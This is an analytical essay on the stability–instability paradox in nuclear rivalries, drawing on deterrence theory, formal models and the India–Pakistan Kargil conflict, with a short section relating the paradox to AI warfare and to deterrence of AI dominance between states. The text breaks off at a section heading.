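# The stability–instability paradox in regional nuclear rivalries and its AI analogue

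## What the stability–instability paradox says

The stability–instability paradox is the claim in international relations that when two rival states both have nuclear weapons, a low risk of nuclear war between them makes lower-level conflict more likely. "Stability" means that neither state expects a nuclear war, and "instability" means violence below that level, such as border fighting, guerrilla campaigns and proxy wars. Western strategists developed the idea in the 1950s and 1960s, when their main worry was a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. After the Cold War, scholars used it mainly to explain conflict between India and Pakistan, and they now apply it well beyond South Asia. Hiim and Tunsjø (2025), in *The U.S.-China Stability-Instability Paradox*, compared the current U.S.-China rivalry with the Cold War. They judged the danger of a limited conventional (non-nuclear) war in the seas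 of East Asia to be greater today than the danger of a land war ever was in divided Europe.

Much policy depends on whether preventing the largest war can make smaller wars more likely. In the Lahore Declaration of February 1999, the prime ministers of India and Pakistan undertook to prevent both nuclear and conventional conflict. The political scientist S. Paul Kapur pointed out in *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (2005) that if the paradox is at work, those two aims conflict, and pursuing both at once could be futile or even dangerous. If the violence has some other cause, the two governments can try to reduce both risks together.

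### The vocabulary of deterrence

Deterrence means discouraging an adversary from acting by making it expect harm that outweighs any gain. The adversary has to believe the threat, so strategists worry about credibility as much as about the number of warheads. The amount of threatened damage needed to deter is not fixed. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Human Factor Deterrence* (1964), it may change with how much danger a state thinks its existence or vital interests are in.

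A nuclear dyad is a pair of rival states that both have nuclear weapons. A first strike is a surprise attack meant to destroy the other state's nuclear weapons. A state that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack has a second-strike capability. In RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter treated this capability as the essence of deterrence. He was disputing a widespread belief that nuclear weapons on both sides had already ruled out global war. When both states in a dyad have a second-strike capability, each can devastate the other's society no matter who shoots first, a condition strategists call mutual vulnerability.

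Escalation is the growth of a conflict in area, aims or weapons, up to and including nuclear use. In a limited war, the parties restrict some of these, or the war's duration, so that neither state risks catastrophic defeat. Kapur counts any conflict fought by guerrillas or proxies as limited, as well as fighting between regular armies, so long as they do not cross official borders on a scale that could ruin the loser.

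With these terms, the paradox can be stated as simple arithmetic. Suppose a government is considering a limited attack. It expects to lose *c* in the fighting itself and sees a probability *p* that the fighting will end in a nuclear war, with a loss of *N*. Its expected loss is *c* + *pN*. Since *N* is enormous, even a modest *p* makes *pN* much larger than *c*. If *p* falls from one in twenty to one in two thousand, an attack that looked insane may start to look acceptable. This calculation is too simple in one important way, because the victim makes a similar one before deciding how hard to hit back.

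### Liddell Hart, Snyder and Jervis

The British military writer B. H. Liddell Hart stated the basic observation in the mid-1950s, soon after the arrival of the hydrogen bomb. To the extent that the new weapon made full-scale war less likely, he wrote, it "increases the possibility of limited war pursued by widespread local aggression". Krepon, in *The Stability-Instability Paradox, Misperception, and Escalation Control in South Asia*, dates the remark to 1954, while Kroenig and Trager (2015), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, date it to 1956. The Spectator's review of Liddell Hart's 1960 collection, *Former Weapons* (1960), suggests that the book reprinted essays from both years. Liddell Hart did not specify what kind of nuclear balance would have this effect.

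The United States tried to close off that route at the time. In 1954 the Eisenhower administration announced "massive retaliation", a threat to answer even non-nuclear aggression with a nuclear attack on the Soviet homeland. Krepon says one reason for the doctrine was to deter local adventures. It did not last, because the Soviet Union could retaliate massively too, and threatening a suicidal war over a minor provocation invites the other side to test the threat.

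In his 1965 essay "The Balance of Power and the Balance of Terror", the American political scientist Glenn Snyder treated deterrence as two connected balances, a conventional balance of power and a nuclear balance of terror. He argued that the more stable the nuclear balance, "the lower the stability of the overall balance at its lower levels of violence" (quoted in Kurita, *Revisiting Strategic Stability*, 2024). He reasoned that if neither side can disarm the other in a first strike, and both know it, each will be less inhibited about starting a conventional war than it would be under an unstable balance. Snyder applied the same reasoning to the limited use of nuclear weapons, so his "lower levels" included more than conventional war, an important point that later summaries tend to omit.

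Kroenig and Trager note that Snyder described this logic without using the phrase "stability–instability paradox", but the American political scientist Robert Jervis credited him with the phrase more than once. Jervis also gave the idea its most compact statement, in a 1984 book that Krepon quotes. He wrote that the more stable the military balance is at the level of all-out nuclear war, the less stable it becomes at lower levels. In *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), he reported that some observers attributed Soviet adventures in Africa to a nuclear stalemate that made it safe for Moscow to send arms, surrogate troops and even its own forces.

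Jervis's larger contribution was to explain why the formula is wrong if taken literally. In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, written as the Cold War was ending, he objected that it would be accurate only if levels of violence were "hermetically sealed off from each other". They are not, because once shooting starts, nobody can be sure where it will stop. The economist Thomas Schelling had called this "the threat that leaves something to chance", and it makes possible a kind of deterrence that Snyder's logic seems to rule out. A state can rationally make a limited military response because it will probably not lead to all-out war, and the response frightens the adversary because of the risk that it will.

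Jervis gives the example of the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, in which both superpowers acted with great care and still feared losing control. A local Soviet officer, acting against Moscow's wishes, shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba, which persuaded President Kennedy that he could not let the crisis continue. According to *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance*, proponents of the "nuclear peace" attribute the near absence of large, direct conventional wars between nuclear states to this danger of unintended escalation. In the arithmetic above, *p* may become small but never reaches zero, and leaders have to guess its size. Jervis's argument strongly suggests that the paradox is a matter of degree.

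### The case it was built for

Snyder and his contemporaries were thinking about Cold War Europe. In 1955 the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) had fewer than twenty-five effective fighting divisions. Kapur compares these with twenty-eight to thirty Soviet divisions in Eastern Europe and another sixty to seventy in the western Soviet Union. Later analysts seriously questioned whether the Soviet advantage was as great as such counts suggest, but Western governments planned as if it were.

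They therefore relied on American nuclear weapons to protect Western Europe, an arrangement strategists call extended deterrence. This made sense while the United States could hit the Soviet Union without suffering much in return. As the Soviet arsenal grew, the promise became harder to believe. An American president might fight a nuclear war to defend the United States, but it was less clear that he would risk American cities to save France or Germany. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev made this argument between 1958 and 1962, while threatening action against Berlin. A contributor to *Book Review Roundtable The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution 30 Years Later*, a set of essays on a book by Jervis, adds that there would probably have been no Berlin crisis without nuclear weapons, since Washington would have been unlikely to guarantee the security of such an exposed city.

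NATO responded by deliberately raising the chance of escalation. Kroenig and Trager observe that strategists did not like to say they wanted to destabilize anything, so they spoke of "coupling" a European war to a global nuclear one. The United States stationed ground troops in Europe as a tripwire. They could not have stopped the Soviet army, but an invasion would have engaged American forces at once and started escalation. The United States also deployed battlefield nuclear weapons there. In a war, the invaders would have attacked these weapons or NATO would have fired them, so a purely conventional campaign was hard to imagine.

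Planners also looked for nuclear strikes that a president might plausibly order. Limited nuclear options were plans to hit a restricted set of Soviet targets and spare the rest. Because the United States could still destroy the spared targets, Moscow had a reason not to retaliate with everything it had, which made the original threat easier to believe. Counterforce weapons, which aim at the enemy's nuclear forces instead of its cities, served a similar purpose.

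Strategists never agreed on whether NATO needed all this. Some wanted to escape mutual vulnerability by combining counterforce strikes with missile defences. Others accepted vulnerability but wanted to be able to fight and win a limited nuclear war. A third group thought both efforts unnecessary because even a slight risk of all-out war would deter a Soviet invasion. Jervis's reasoning about chance fits this last view.

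The Soviet Union never invaded Western Europe. Kapur credits NATO's measures, arguing that the alliance saw the danger the paradox describes and raised the risk of escalation enough to offset it. Kurita observes that scholars still debate whether the Soviet Union wanted to move the border in Europe at all. He also notes a widespread American belief that nuclear forces were deterring a conventional attack despite mutual vulnerability, which fits poorly with Snyder's version of the paradox. Europe shows what the paradox means and how seriously governments took it, but it is poor evidence that the paradox is true, because the absence of an invasion is compatible with all of these accounts.

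### Two meanings of "stability"

Part of the trouble in this literature is that writers use "stability" in different senses. Some use it to mean that both sides have secure second-strike forces, so neither feels pressure to shoot first in a crisis. Kurita, following a RAND report of the late 1980s, calls this first-strike stability. It depends on how vulnerable the two arsenals are. Kapur uses "strategic stability" to mean a low probability that conventional war will escalate to the nuclear level. He adds that this probability is a matter of what decision-makers perceive, and their perceptions can change.

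Official usage does not clarify what "strategic stability" means. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) found that, at its broadest, the term can mean an environment of peaceful and harmonious relations between states. The United States is the most consistent user of the term, yet its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review used "stable", "stability" and "instability" 49 times without defining them.

Two states could have missiles that are perfectly safe from surprise attack, while one of them has a much weaker army and is about to lose a conventional war that threatens its survival. That state might use nuclear weapons even though it knew that retaliation would follow. The two states would have first-strike stability, but a conventional war between them would still be quite likely to turn nuclear.

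Snyder argues, in effect, that secure forces on both sides make a nuclear reply to conventional attack suicidal, which makes escalation unlikely and therefore makes conventional attack less dangerous. Any of these steps can fail. Kapur maintains that "stability" in the paradox originally meant a low chance of escalation, although Snyder's sentence about first-strike capability suggests that he started from the arsenals. Kapur's definition is still more useful for testing the claim, because an attacker has to estimate the chance of escalation. From here on, strategic stability refers only to a low probability that conventional fighting will escalate to nuclear use.

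### India and Pakistan in outline

The main test of the paradox since the Cold War has been the rivalry over Kashmir, a Muslim-majority territory whose maharaja joined it to India in 1947. India regards the accession as final, while Pakistan considers it illegal and undemocratic and points out that India never held the plebiscite it promised. According to Kapur, Pakistan launched wars in 1947 and 1965 to take the territory. Since a 1972 agreement, a de facto border called the Line of Control has separated the Indian-held and Pakistani-held parts.

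When Kapur wrote, India would have accepted that line as permanent, but Pakistan would not. Scholars therefore call Pakistan the revisionist state, meaning that it wants to change existing borders, and India the status quo state. Neither term is a moral judgment. Kapur traces the insurgency that broke out in Indian Kashmir in the late 1980s to decades of Indian misrule, including rigged elections. Pakistan then trained and armed the insurgents and helped them cross the line.

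Both countries probably had usable nuclear weapons by the end of the 1980s. In May 1998 both tested them and declared themselves nuclear powers.

India's conventional forces are much stronger than Pakistan's. In figures from 2002 and 2003, India had about 1,173,000 active troops to Pakistan's 550,000, 744 combat aircraft to 374, and about 3,900 main battle tanks to 2,300. But India would need time to use this advantage because it spreads its army widely in peacetime. The two sides are roughly equal near the border, and Pakistan might field the larger force at first. Kapur estimated that India could have about twenty-five divisions to Pakistan's twenty-one after three weeks, and twenty-eight to twenty-one after six.

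Pakistan wants to move its border with India but has the smaller army, whereas in Cold War Europe the Soviet Union, which the West suspected of wanting to move the border, had the larger one. Kapur's objection to the usual account starts from this difference, because a low risk of nuclear war should leave Pakistan more exposed to Indian retaliation.

### Two questions about AI

Artificial intelligence bears on the paradox in two ways that are easy to confuse. First, nuclear-armed rivals may use AI to fight each other, for instance in drones, surveillance, target selection or cyber operations. Nuclear war is then still the outcome both sides most want to avoid, and the question is whether AI makes limited fighting more or less likely to end in it.

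AI deterrence raises a separate question. Great powers would try to prevent one another from gaining or using decisive AI capabilities by threatening a costly response. Under one proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. If such threats worked, they would set a new upper limit on conflict alongside the nuclear one, and the states that felt freer to fight below it might be smaller states rather than the great powers. Evidence on one question will not answer the other. Proof that drones make clashes on the Line of Control easier to contain, for example, would not show whether a standoff between Washington and Beijing over AI encourages smaller states to attack their neighbours.

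## Two explanations of why nuclear weapons might encourage limited war

Scholars have given two reasons why, under the paradox, a state might start a limited war against a nuclear-armed rival. One is that the state thinks a small war is very unlikely to turn nuclear. The other is that the state is weaker and its stronger opponent fears that a big war would turn nuclear. Writers often use the same name for both explanations, but they lead to opposite predictions about whether limited war would become more or less common if nuclear escalation became less likely.

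### The premises of each explanation

The low-risk mechanism follows Snyder's reasoning. When both states have secure arsenals, neither believes that the other would answer a limited attack with nuclear weapons. A would-be attacker therefore considers only the conventional forces it would face, and attacks if it expects to defeat them. Knowing that the war would stay conventional does not help a state that would lose it.

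In the escalation-risk mechanism, a small attack by guerrillas, or by troops who seize a strip of mountain, is unlikely to lead to immediate nuclear use, but a full-scale conventional war might well lead to it. A state facing catastrophic defeat could turn to its nuclear weapons, or leaders could lose control of events. The stronger state knows this and holds back its full conventional strength. The weaker state expects that restraint and attacks because it can withstand a limited response.

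If both governments become more confident that even a large war would stay conventional, attacks become more likely under the low-risk mechanism, because the attacker has less to fear. They become less likely under the escalation-risk mechanism, because the weaker state has lost its protection against the stronger state's army.

Both explanations assume that a government decided to attack, which is not always a safe assumption. The Carnegie Endowment noted that Pakistan's history of using militant proxies makes it hard to tell whether an attack reflects the government's intentions. If India misjudges how divided Pakistan's leaders are, both sides are more likely to behave unpredictably.

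### One name for two causes

In 2005 Kapur found that nearly all scholars blamed the paradox for the violence in South Asia, but that they gave conflicting accounts of how it worked. Sumit Ganguly thought the 1999 war at Kargil, in Kashmir, fitted the paradox closely. He attributed the paradox's effects to a "fear of nuclear escalation", and Lowell Dittmer wrote in much the same terms. Kenneth Waltz, the best-known advocate of the view that nuclear weapons keep the peace, argued that states can fight at low levels because they cannot fight at high ones. Scott Sagan, Waltz's opponent in a long debate over the spread of nuclear weapons, wrote of a belief that a stable nuclear balance lets states take offensive action "with impunity".

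Kapur read Ganguly and Dittmer as pointing to the danger of escalation, and Waltz and Sagan as pointing to the absence of that danger. He did not claim that any of them had worked out a full theory. Waltz's remark is hard to classify. If he meant that states cannot fight large wars because those wars would turn nuclear, his view is close to Ganguly's.

The two explanations are easy to confuse because both begin with the fear of nuclear war. Even the abstract of Kapur's article defines the paradox with the claim that the risk of nuclear war makes escalation unlikely. The difference is that the low-risk mechanism depends on the attacker having little fear of escalation, while the escalation-risk mechanism depends on the defender fearing it.

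### Kapur's argument

Kapur observed that Pakistani forces or their proxies had repeatedly crossed the Line of Control, while India, with the larger army, had not struck back across it. He concluded that a low chance of nuclear escalation could not explain this pattern, because it would give Pakistan strong reasons to be careful and India little reason to hold back. If both governments were sure that even a large war would stay conventional, Pakistan could not credibly threaten to use nuclear weapons. India could then answer a raid with an invasion, and over several months it could destroy Pakistan's main forces and take territory in Kashmir, West Punjab and Sindh.

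The low-risk mechanism made sense in Cold War Europe because the Soviet Union was the stronger side. Kapur argued that if it had been weaker than NATO, a low risk of nuclear war would not have tempted it to invade. A stronger NATO would not have been tempted either, because it wanted to hold Western Europe and had no plan to seize the East. In South Asia the revisionist state is the weaker one, so a low risk of nuclear war discourages it from attacking.

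Pakistan's boldness therefore depended on two separate risks. The risk that a limited attack would immediately start a nuclear war had to be low enough for Pakistan to dare to attack, while the risk that a full-scale war would turn nuclear had to be high enough to make India afraid to start one. Kapur added that greater danger encourages the weaker state only "up to a point". If even a border raid were likely to lead to the use of nuclear weapons, the weaker state would stop raiding.

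Kapur supported this with interviews. Benazir Bhutto, who was Pakistan's prime minister in 1989, told him that top army officers were convinced India "could not resort to conventional war" over Pakistan's support for the Kashmir insurgency. In their view, India knew that Pakistan could answer a military setback with nuclear weapons. Jalil Jilani, a senior official in Pakistan's foreign ministry, said in 2004 that a conventional conflict could always get out of hand, and that awareness of this had deterred India. Both were speaking well after the event, and Bhutto was reporting what generals had thought. Still, the reasoning they described clearly matches the escalation-risk mechanism.

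Nuclear danger was also useful to Pakistan because it drew in outsiders. Pakistan has long wanted other countries to mediate over Kashmir, while India has insisted that the two governments settle the matter alone. Bhutto recalled the hope that a small uprising might bring the United Nations back to the dispute. Much of the outside interest depends on the danger that a clash might turn nuclear, which gives other governments a reason to step in even if India objects. Kapur thought Pakistan could hope for a better settlement from them than it could win by itself.

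Kapur's last piece of evidence was that Indian officials came to believe after Kargil that Pakistan had been exaggerating the danger. George Fernandes, a former defence minister, reasoned that a nuclear exchange might kill part of India's population but could wipe Pakistan out, so Pakistan would not start one. V. P. Malik, a former army chief, concluded that if Pakistan could fight a limited war without nuclear escalation, so could India. As their confidence grew, Indian leaders threatened to use force against Pakistan, and cross-border violence later declined. Kapur took this as a sign that greater strategic stability had helped the defender. He conceded that international pressure, renewed talks and the scandal over the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling had also played a part, which makes the timing weak evidence.

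Kapur recommended arms control and confidence-building measures to reduce the danger of escalation, because that danger gives a weaker revisionist state cover to attack. This is the opposite of NATO's Cold War policy, which was to make escalation more likely. He thought the same reasoning might apply to North Korea and Iran.

### A worked example

A small calculation shows how each mechanism can apply to a different kind of state. The numbers are illustrative and are not estimates for India or Pakistan.

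Suppose a challenger can seize territory worth 10 to each side, and each side would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. If the challenger seizes it, the defender can make a limited or a full reply. A limited reply recovers half the territory, with ordinary losses of 1 and a 0.1% risk of nuclear war. The expected loss from that risk is 0.1% of 1,000, or 1, so the defender ends up 5 − 1 − 1 = 3 better off than if it did nothing. A full reply recovers all the territory, with ordinary losses of 3 and a nuclear risk *r*, so it is worth 7 − 1,000*r*. The defender replies fully only if 7 − 1,000*r* is more than 3, which means *r* must be below 0.4%.

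In the first case, the challenger has the weaker army. If the reply is limited, it keeps territory worth 5, loses 2 in the fighting and bears a nuclear risk equivalent to losing another 1, for a net gain of 2. If the reply is full, it keeps no territory, loses 8 and still bears the nuclear risk. It therefore attacks only if it expects a limited reply, and so only when *r* is above 0.4%.

Now suppose the challenger has the stronger army, but taking the territory would require a full-scale war, as a Soviet invasion of Western Europe would have. The challenger would win the territory, worth 10, and lose 3 in the fighting. Attacking is worth 7 − 1,000*r* to the challenger, so it attacks only when *r* is below 0.7%.

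| Risk that a full war turns nuclear (*r*) | Defender's better reply to the weaker challenger | Weaker challenger's result if it attacks | Stronger challenger's result if it attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Full | −9 (stays at peace) | +6 (attacks) |
| 0.3% | Full | −11 (stays at peace) | +4 (attacks) |
| 0.5% | Limited | +2 (attacks) | +2 (attacks) |
| 1.0% | Limited | +2 (attacks) | −3 (stays at peace) |

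Raising *r* to 1% would deter the stronger challenger, which was the aim of NATO's policy. Against the weaker challenger, the same policy would lead to an attack that a lower risk would have prevented. A government that copied NATO's policy without considering which kind of opponent it faced could make an attack more likely.

The 0.4% threshold depends on how much the defender values the territory. If it were worth 20 to the defender, a full reply would be the better choice up to a risk of 0.9%. A weaker challenger that underestimates the anger it will cause may therefore rely on a risk too small to deter a full reply.

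The example also shows why Kapur says "up to a point." If *r* stays at 1% but the nuclear risk of the limited fighting rises from 0.1% to 0.35%, the weaker challenger's gain of 2 becomes a loss of 0.5, so the challenger stays at peace.

### Replies to Kapur

Ganguly, in *Nuclear Stability in South Asia*, replied in 2008 that nuclear weapons had made full-scale war between India and Pakistan less likely and the region therefore more stable. He expected deterrence to hold unless India acquired and deployed workable missile defences. He contradicts Kapur less than he appears to, because he was asking how likely a full-scale war was, while Kapur was asking how likely such a war would be to turn nuclear. Both are right in the last row of the table, where full-scale war never happens because it is so dangerous.

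Kapur and Ganguly mainly disagree about how long this can last. According to Ganguly's summary of Kapur's later work, Kapur feared that repeated provocation would exhaust India's patience and push it into the large war it had been avoiding. Ganguly thought that nuclear weapons had been critical in stopping the crises from growing into such a war.

A defender of Snyder could fairly answer that Kapur kept more of the paradox than he admitted, because his account still requires that a limited attack be unlikely to trigger immediate nuclear use, which is a kind of stability. But this does not support the claim that making large wars less likely would lead to more small ones.

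India's change of policy is harder for Kapur to reconcile with his argument. Once Indian leaders thought escalation less likely, Malik's position became "All-out conventional war, no. Limited conventional war, yes." Kapur considered this change stabilizing because he saw it as a defence of the existing border. But India became more willing to fight a limited war because it saw less nuclear danger, as the low-risk mechanism predicts. The two mechanisms could therefore operate in the same rivalry, with one explaining Pakistan's attacks and the other India's replies.

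Another difficulty is that Pakistan attacked India in 1947 and 1965, when it had no nuclear weapons, so its military weakness was evidently not enough to stop it. India's behavior supports Kapur's argument better. In 1965 India answered an attack in Kashmir by widening the war elsewhere along the border, but in 1999 it chose not to, which Kapur attributed at least partly to fear of Pakistan's nuclear weapons.

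Other scholars doubt that Pakistan was calculating so carefully. Sagan argues that professional armies have rigid routines and narrow interests that can make deterrence fail, especially when civilian control is weak. Timothy Hoyt blames the Pakistani military's "strategic myopia", a habit of misjudging a more powerful opponent. Kapur agrees that Pakistan's army chased tactical gains at the expense of strategy and overrated what nuclear weapons could win for it, but he thinks limited conflict would have been likely anyway. The two views are difficult to separate in practice, because an army that overrates its nuclear protection will act as if *r* were high, whatever its actual value.

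### Powell: more power, more risk

Powell (2015) modeled the problem formally in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*. In older models of brinkmanship, states compete by raising the risk of nuclear war until one of them gives way, and the balance of military strength plays almost no part. Powell added a trade-off that leaders have faced in real crises: sending more forces improves a state's chance of winning but also makes nuclear escalation more likely.

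In Schram's *Appendix For "Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance"* (2025), the challenger moves first and decides how much force to use, which fixes its chance of winning the conventional fight. The defender then decides how much nuclear risk the fight will carry, for example by putting its nuclear forces on higher alert. The defender can do this without changing who would win on the battlefield.

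A simple example, not Powell's own model, shows how the trade-off limits the use of force. Suppose the prize is worth 10, a nuclear war would be a loss of 1,000, and the chance of nuclear war is 1% multiplied by the square of the challenger's chance of winning, *p*. The challenger's expected gain is then about 10*p* − 10*p*², which is greatest when *p* is 50%. If the 1% becomes 2%, the best choice of *p* falls to 25%, so the challenger still fights but with much less force.

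Powell found that the more likely it is that the defender is more resolved than the challenger, the less military power the challenger uses. He also found that when the strategic balance is less stable, meaning that extra force raises the nuclear risk more steeply, large-scale fighting becomes rarer and small-scale fighting more common. He presents this as a formal version of the stability–instability paradox.

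Yet Powell's result for small conflicts contradicts Snyder's formula, in which greater nuclear stability leads to more violence at lower levels. In Powell's model, a less stable balance makes small conflicts more likely. Only his result for large conflicts agrees with Snyder, since a more stable balance makes those more likely. The table above shows the same pattern, because as *r* rises, the stronger state's full-scale war disappears and the weaker state's limited attack appears. Powell's paper therefore supports the escalation-risk mechanism better than it supports the paradox as Snyder stated it.

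The trade-off varies by weapon and plan. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a state can coerce a nuclear-armed opponent if it has a limited conventional option that would succeed militarily without crossing the escalation thresholds it wants to respect. This matters because the escalation-risk mechanism works only while the defender's limited reply is fairly weak. If the limited reply in the worked example recovered 8 instead of 5, at the same cost and risk, the weaker challenger would lose 1 by attacking. The defender could then deter that challenger without threatening full-scale war.

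### Schram: long wars are the dangerous ones

In *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance*, the political scientist Peter Schram argues that the nuclear risk of a war depends mostly on how long it lasts. In a longer war, there are more chances for warning systems to fail, for soldiers to exceed their orders, or for an army attacking its enemy's communications to accidentally threaten that enemy's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Evenly matched armies tend to fight for longer, because neither has an obvious reason to stop. Schram therefore rejects the assumption that extra forces always raise the nuclear risk. They raise it if they bring the two sides closer to parity, but lower it if they make the war one-sided.

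In his model the defender first chooses its forces, which fix its chance *p* of winning a conventional war. The challenger decides whether to challenge, and the defender then gives way or fights. A war ends in victory for one side or in an accidental nuclear exchange. The probability of the nuclear ending is

*np*(1 − *p*) / [α + *np*(1 − *p*)],

where *n* is the rate at which nuclear accidents threaten to happen and α sets how fast wars end conventionally. With the values behind one of Schram's diagrams (*n* = 0.04 and α = 0.1), an even contest has about a 9% chance of ending in a nuclear exchange. If one side has a 90% chance of winning, the figure falls to about 3.5%.

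To deter a challenge, the defender needs enough forces that it is willing to fight and the challenger expects to lose more than it gains from a war. A higher nuclear risk makes war worse for both sides, so the challenger is easier to deter but the defender is less willing to fight. In Schram's formulas, the defender will fight only if *p* is at least 1 − α*v*/(*c* + *nN*), where *v* is the value it places on the territory, *c* its running cost of fighting and *N* its loss in a nuclear war. The challenger holds back once *p* reaches α*v*/(*c* + *nN*), where *v*, *c* and *N* are now the challenger's.

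Both effects can show up in a single case. Suppose the costs are those Schram uses for another set of diagrams, with territory worth 20 to the defender and 5 to the challenger. When *n* is 0.001, the defender needs a 65% chance of winning to deter the challenger. When *n* is 0.03, it needs only 44%, because the challenger is more frightened. When *n* is 0.06, it needs 52%, because the defender's own reluctance has become the main problem.

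Schram expects nuclear risk to let the defender use fewer troops when both sides value the territory highly, as with West Germany in the Cold War. When both sides care less, as in many Cold War disputes outside Europe, the defender may need more troops, or it may give up.

The implications for the paradox depend on whether one counts wars or challenges. In the model, a higher nuclear risk always means fewer wars, so greater stability means more wars, consistent with the low-risk mechanism. But a higher risk can also lead to more challenges, because a challenger that expects the defender to back down can take what it wants without a fight. Similarly, in the worked example, if the nuclear risk of limited fighting rose to 0.5% while *r* stayed at 1%, even a limited reply would leave the defender worse off than doing nothing, so the challenger could keep everything it had seized.

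Schram also finds that when the defender does expect to fight, nuclear risk gives it a reason to make the war short. It may do so by committing either fewer forces or many more, whereas Powell's model leads only to restraint. Schram concludes that the paradox may not appear where an aggressive move would reduce the danger of escalation.

Schram gives two examples. In November 1956 the Soviet Union sent 30,000 troops into Hungary and crushed a revolution in eight days. Khrushchev later told his son that the Americans had possibly not had time to intervene. In 2019 India ended the special autonomy of the part of Kashmir it held, and sent 40,000 to 45,000 more soldiers and police there in case Pakistan responded. These cases show that a nuclear-armed state can act with overwhelming force during a dispute with another, but they are weaker evidence about its motives. Schram acknowledges that a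 government has many reasons to end a revolt quickly, and he had no access to the Indian government's deliberations. Neither case led to a war between nuclear powers.

The model also fits Kapur's argument imperfectly. It has only one kind of war, so it cannot represent a defender that chooses a small reply because it fears a large war. It excludes deliberate nuclear use, on the grounds that the territory at stake is not a matter of survival. Bhutto, however, described a deliberate threat to use nuclear weapons if Pakistan was losing. A swift, one-sided Indian victory would be the safest kind of war in Schram's model, but it might be the most dangerous kind if Pakistan's threat was sincere.

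In the appendix, Schram fairly objects to Powell in return that a state can claim to have put its nuclear forces on a hair trigger without having done so, and its opponent may not believe it. Troops and tanks are much easier to see. Schram adds that most of his results would hold even if more force always meant more risk. The exception is his finding about short, decisive wars, which is the result that matters most to a government deciding how hard to strike a nuclear-armed neighbour.

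### Limited war as a mistake

Kilgour and Zagare (2007), in *Explaining Limited Conflicts*, object to basing deterrence on chance. They point out that American and Soviet leaders were extremely cautious in the worst crises of the Cold War and showed little appetite for competing in risk-taking. In their model, the danger comes from what the opponent may choose to do. A challenger decides whether to start a conflict, and the defender can concede, respond in kind or escalate. If the defender responds in kind, the challenger can keep the conflict limited or escalate it, and if the challenger escalates, the defender can do the same.

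Kilgour and Zagare assume that both sides would rather keep the status quo than fight a limited conflict. If each also knows the other's preferences, limited conflict never happens in their model. Either the challenger stays at peace, or it attacks and the defender concedes at once. Limited conflict requires uncertainty about whether the defender will respond in kind. Usually the challenger correctly guesses that the defender will concede. Occasionally the defender surprises it with a limited response, and the challenger goes no further because it expects the defender to match any escalation.

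This conclusion fails to hold in the worked example only because the weaker challenger gains 2 from a limited war. Suppose fighting reduced that challenger's payoff by 5 instead of 2. It would then lose 1 if the defender made a limited reply and gain 10 if the defender did nothing, so it would attack only if it thought there was more than a one-in-eleven chance of the defender doing nothing. Any limited war that followed would result from a bad guess about the defender's response, and both states would have been better off without it.

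## Kargil, the 2001–02 standoff and Mumbai, 1999 to 2008

Pakistan's army made a bad guess of this kind in the winter of 1998–99, when it sent soldiers across the Line of Control near Kargil, in the north of Indian-held Kashmir. It expected them to hold mountain posts until a ceasefire let them stay. No ceasefire came, and India fought its way back up the mountains. Two more crises followed, after gunmen attacked India's parliament in December 2001 and the city of Mumbai in November 2008. India did not invade Pakistan in any of the three crises. Nuclear weapons might explain Pakistan's boldness, India's restraint, both or neither.

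### The incursion at Kargil

The Kargil Committee's *From Surprise To Reckoning* (2000), an Indian government inquiry's report, reconstructed the operation from captured diaries and intercepted messages. Pakistani reconnaissance parties began crossing the Line of Control in late January or early February 1999, so some were probably already on the Indian side when the two prime ministers met at Lahore later in February. Most of the force followed in late April. The men slipped through gaps between the Indian army's winter posts, and Indian patrol helicopters repeatedly flew over them without seeing them. India learned of them only on 3 May, from shepherds who sometimes gathered information for the local brigade.

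Kapur writes that the Pakistanis took a strip 8 to 12 kilometres deep along a 150-kilometre front, though the Kargil Committee put the depth at no more than 8 or 9 kilometres. From heights of 14,000 to 16,000 feet, they could threaten the Srinagar–Leh road, which supplies the Indian troops facing China in Ladakh. India had fewer than ten infantry battalions in the sector in May and more than fifty by late July. Many of the new arrivals had to get used to the altitude before they could attack uphill under artillery and machine-gun fire.

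The fighting lasted about eight weeks by Kapur's count and seventy-four days according to a study for the Carnegie Endowment. It caused more than 1,000 battle deaths, the threshold political scientists commonly use to define a war. India reported 474 dead and 1,109 wounded. South Asian Voices (2024), an online magazine on the region's security, puts Pakistan's death toll higher than India's.

Pakistan denied that its soldiers were at Kargil. In *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, the former Indian diplomat Rakesh Sood (2026) writes that Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif telephoned his Indian counterpart, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, on 24 May and told him that the intruders were mujahideen, or Islamic guerrillas, who had nothing to do with the army. Three days later Pakistan's foreign minister claimed that nobody knew who they were. By then Indian intelligence had recorded a call between the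 army chief, General Pervez Musharraf, who was in Beijing, and his chief of general staff in Islamabad. The call left little doubt that the army had planned and run the operation. India gave transcripts to Sharif and to other governments. In August Pakistan gave gallantry awards to nearly a hundred soldiers, most of them dead. It later admitted that its troops had entered Indian territory, but claimed that they did so only after the fighting had started.

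How much Sharif knew matters because both explanations of the paradox assume a government that weighs risks. Musharraf said he had discussed the operation with political leaders in November 1998, and the Kargil Committee thought it reasonable to assume that Sharif knew its broad outline when he welcomed Vajpayee to Lahore. Sood writes that the generals never fully briefed the civilians. Both accounts can be true if Sharif approved an outline without hearing how far the troops would go. On that reading, Kargil was mainly an army decision, although the committee could not tell whether soldiers or politicians had first proposed it.

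The plan made little military sense without foreign intervention. Many forward posts held food for only two or three days, and supply parties could not reach them under air attack and shellfire. The committee inferred that the planners expected foreign governments to arrange a ceasefire after a few days of counterattacks, leaving the troops in place. In the recorded telephone calls, the two generals talked about early international intervention, which supports this inference.

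### What nuclear weapons had to do with the attack

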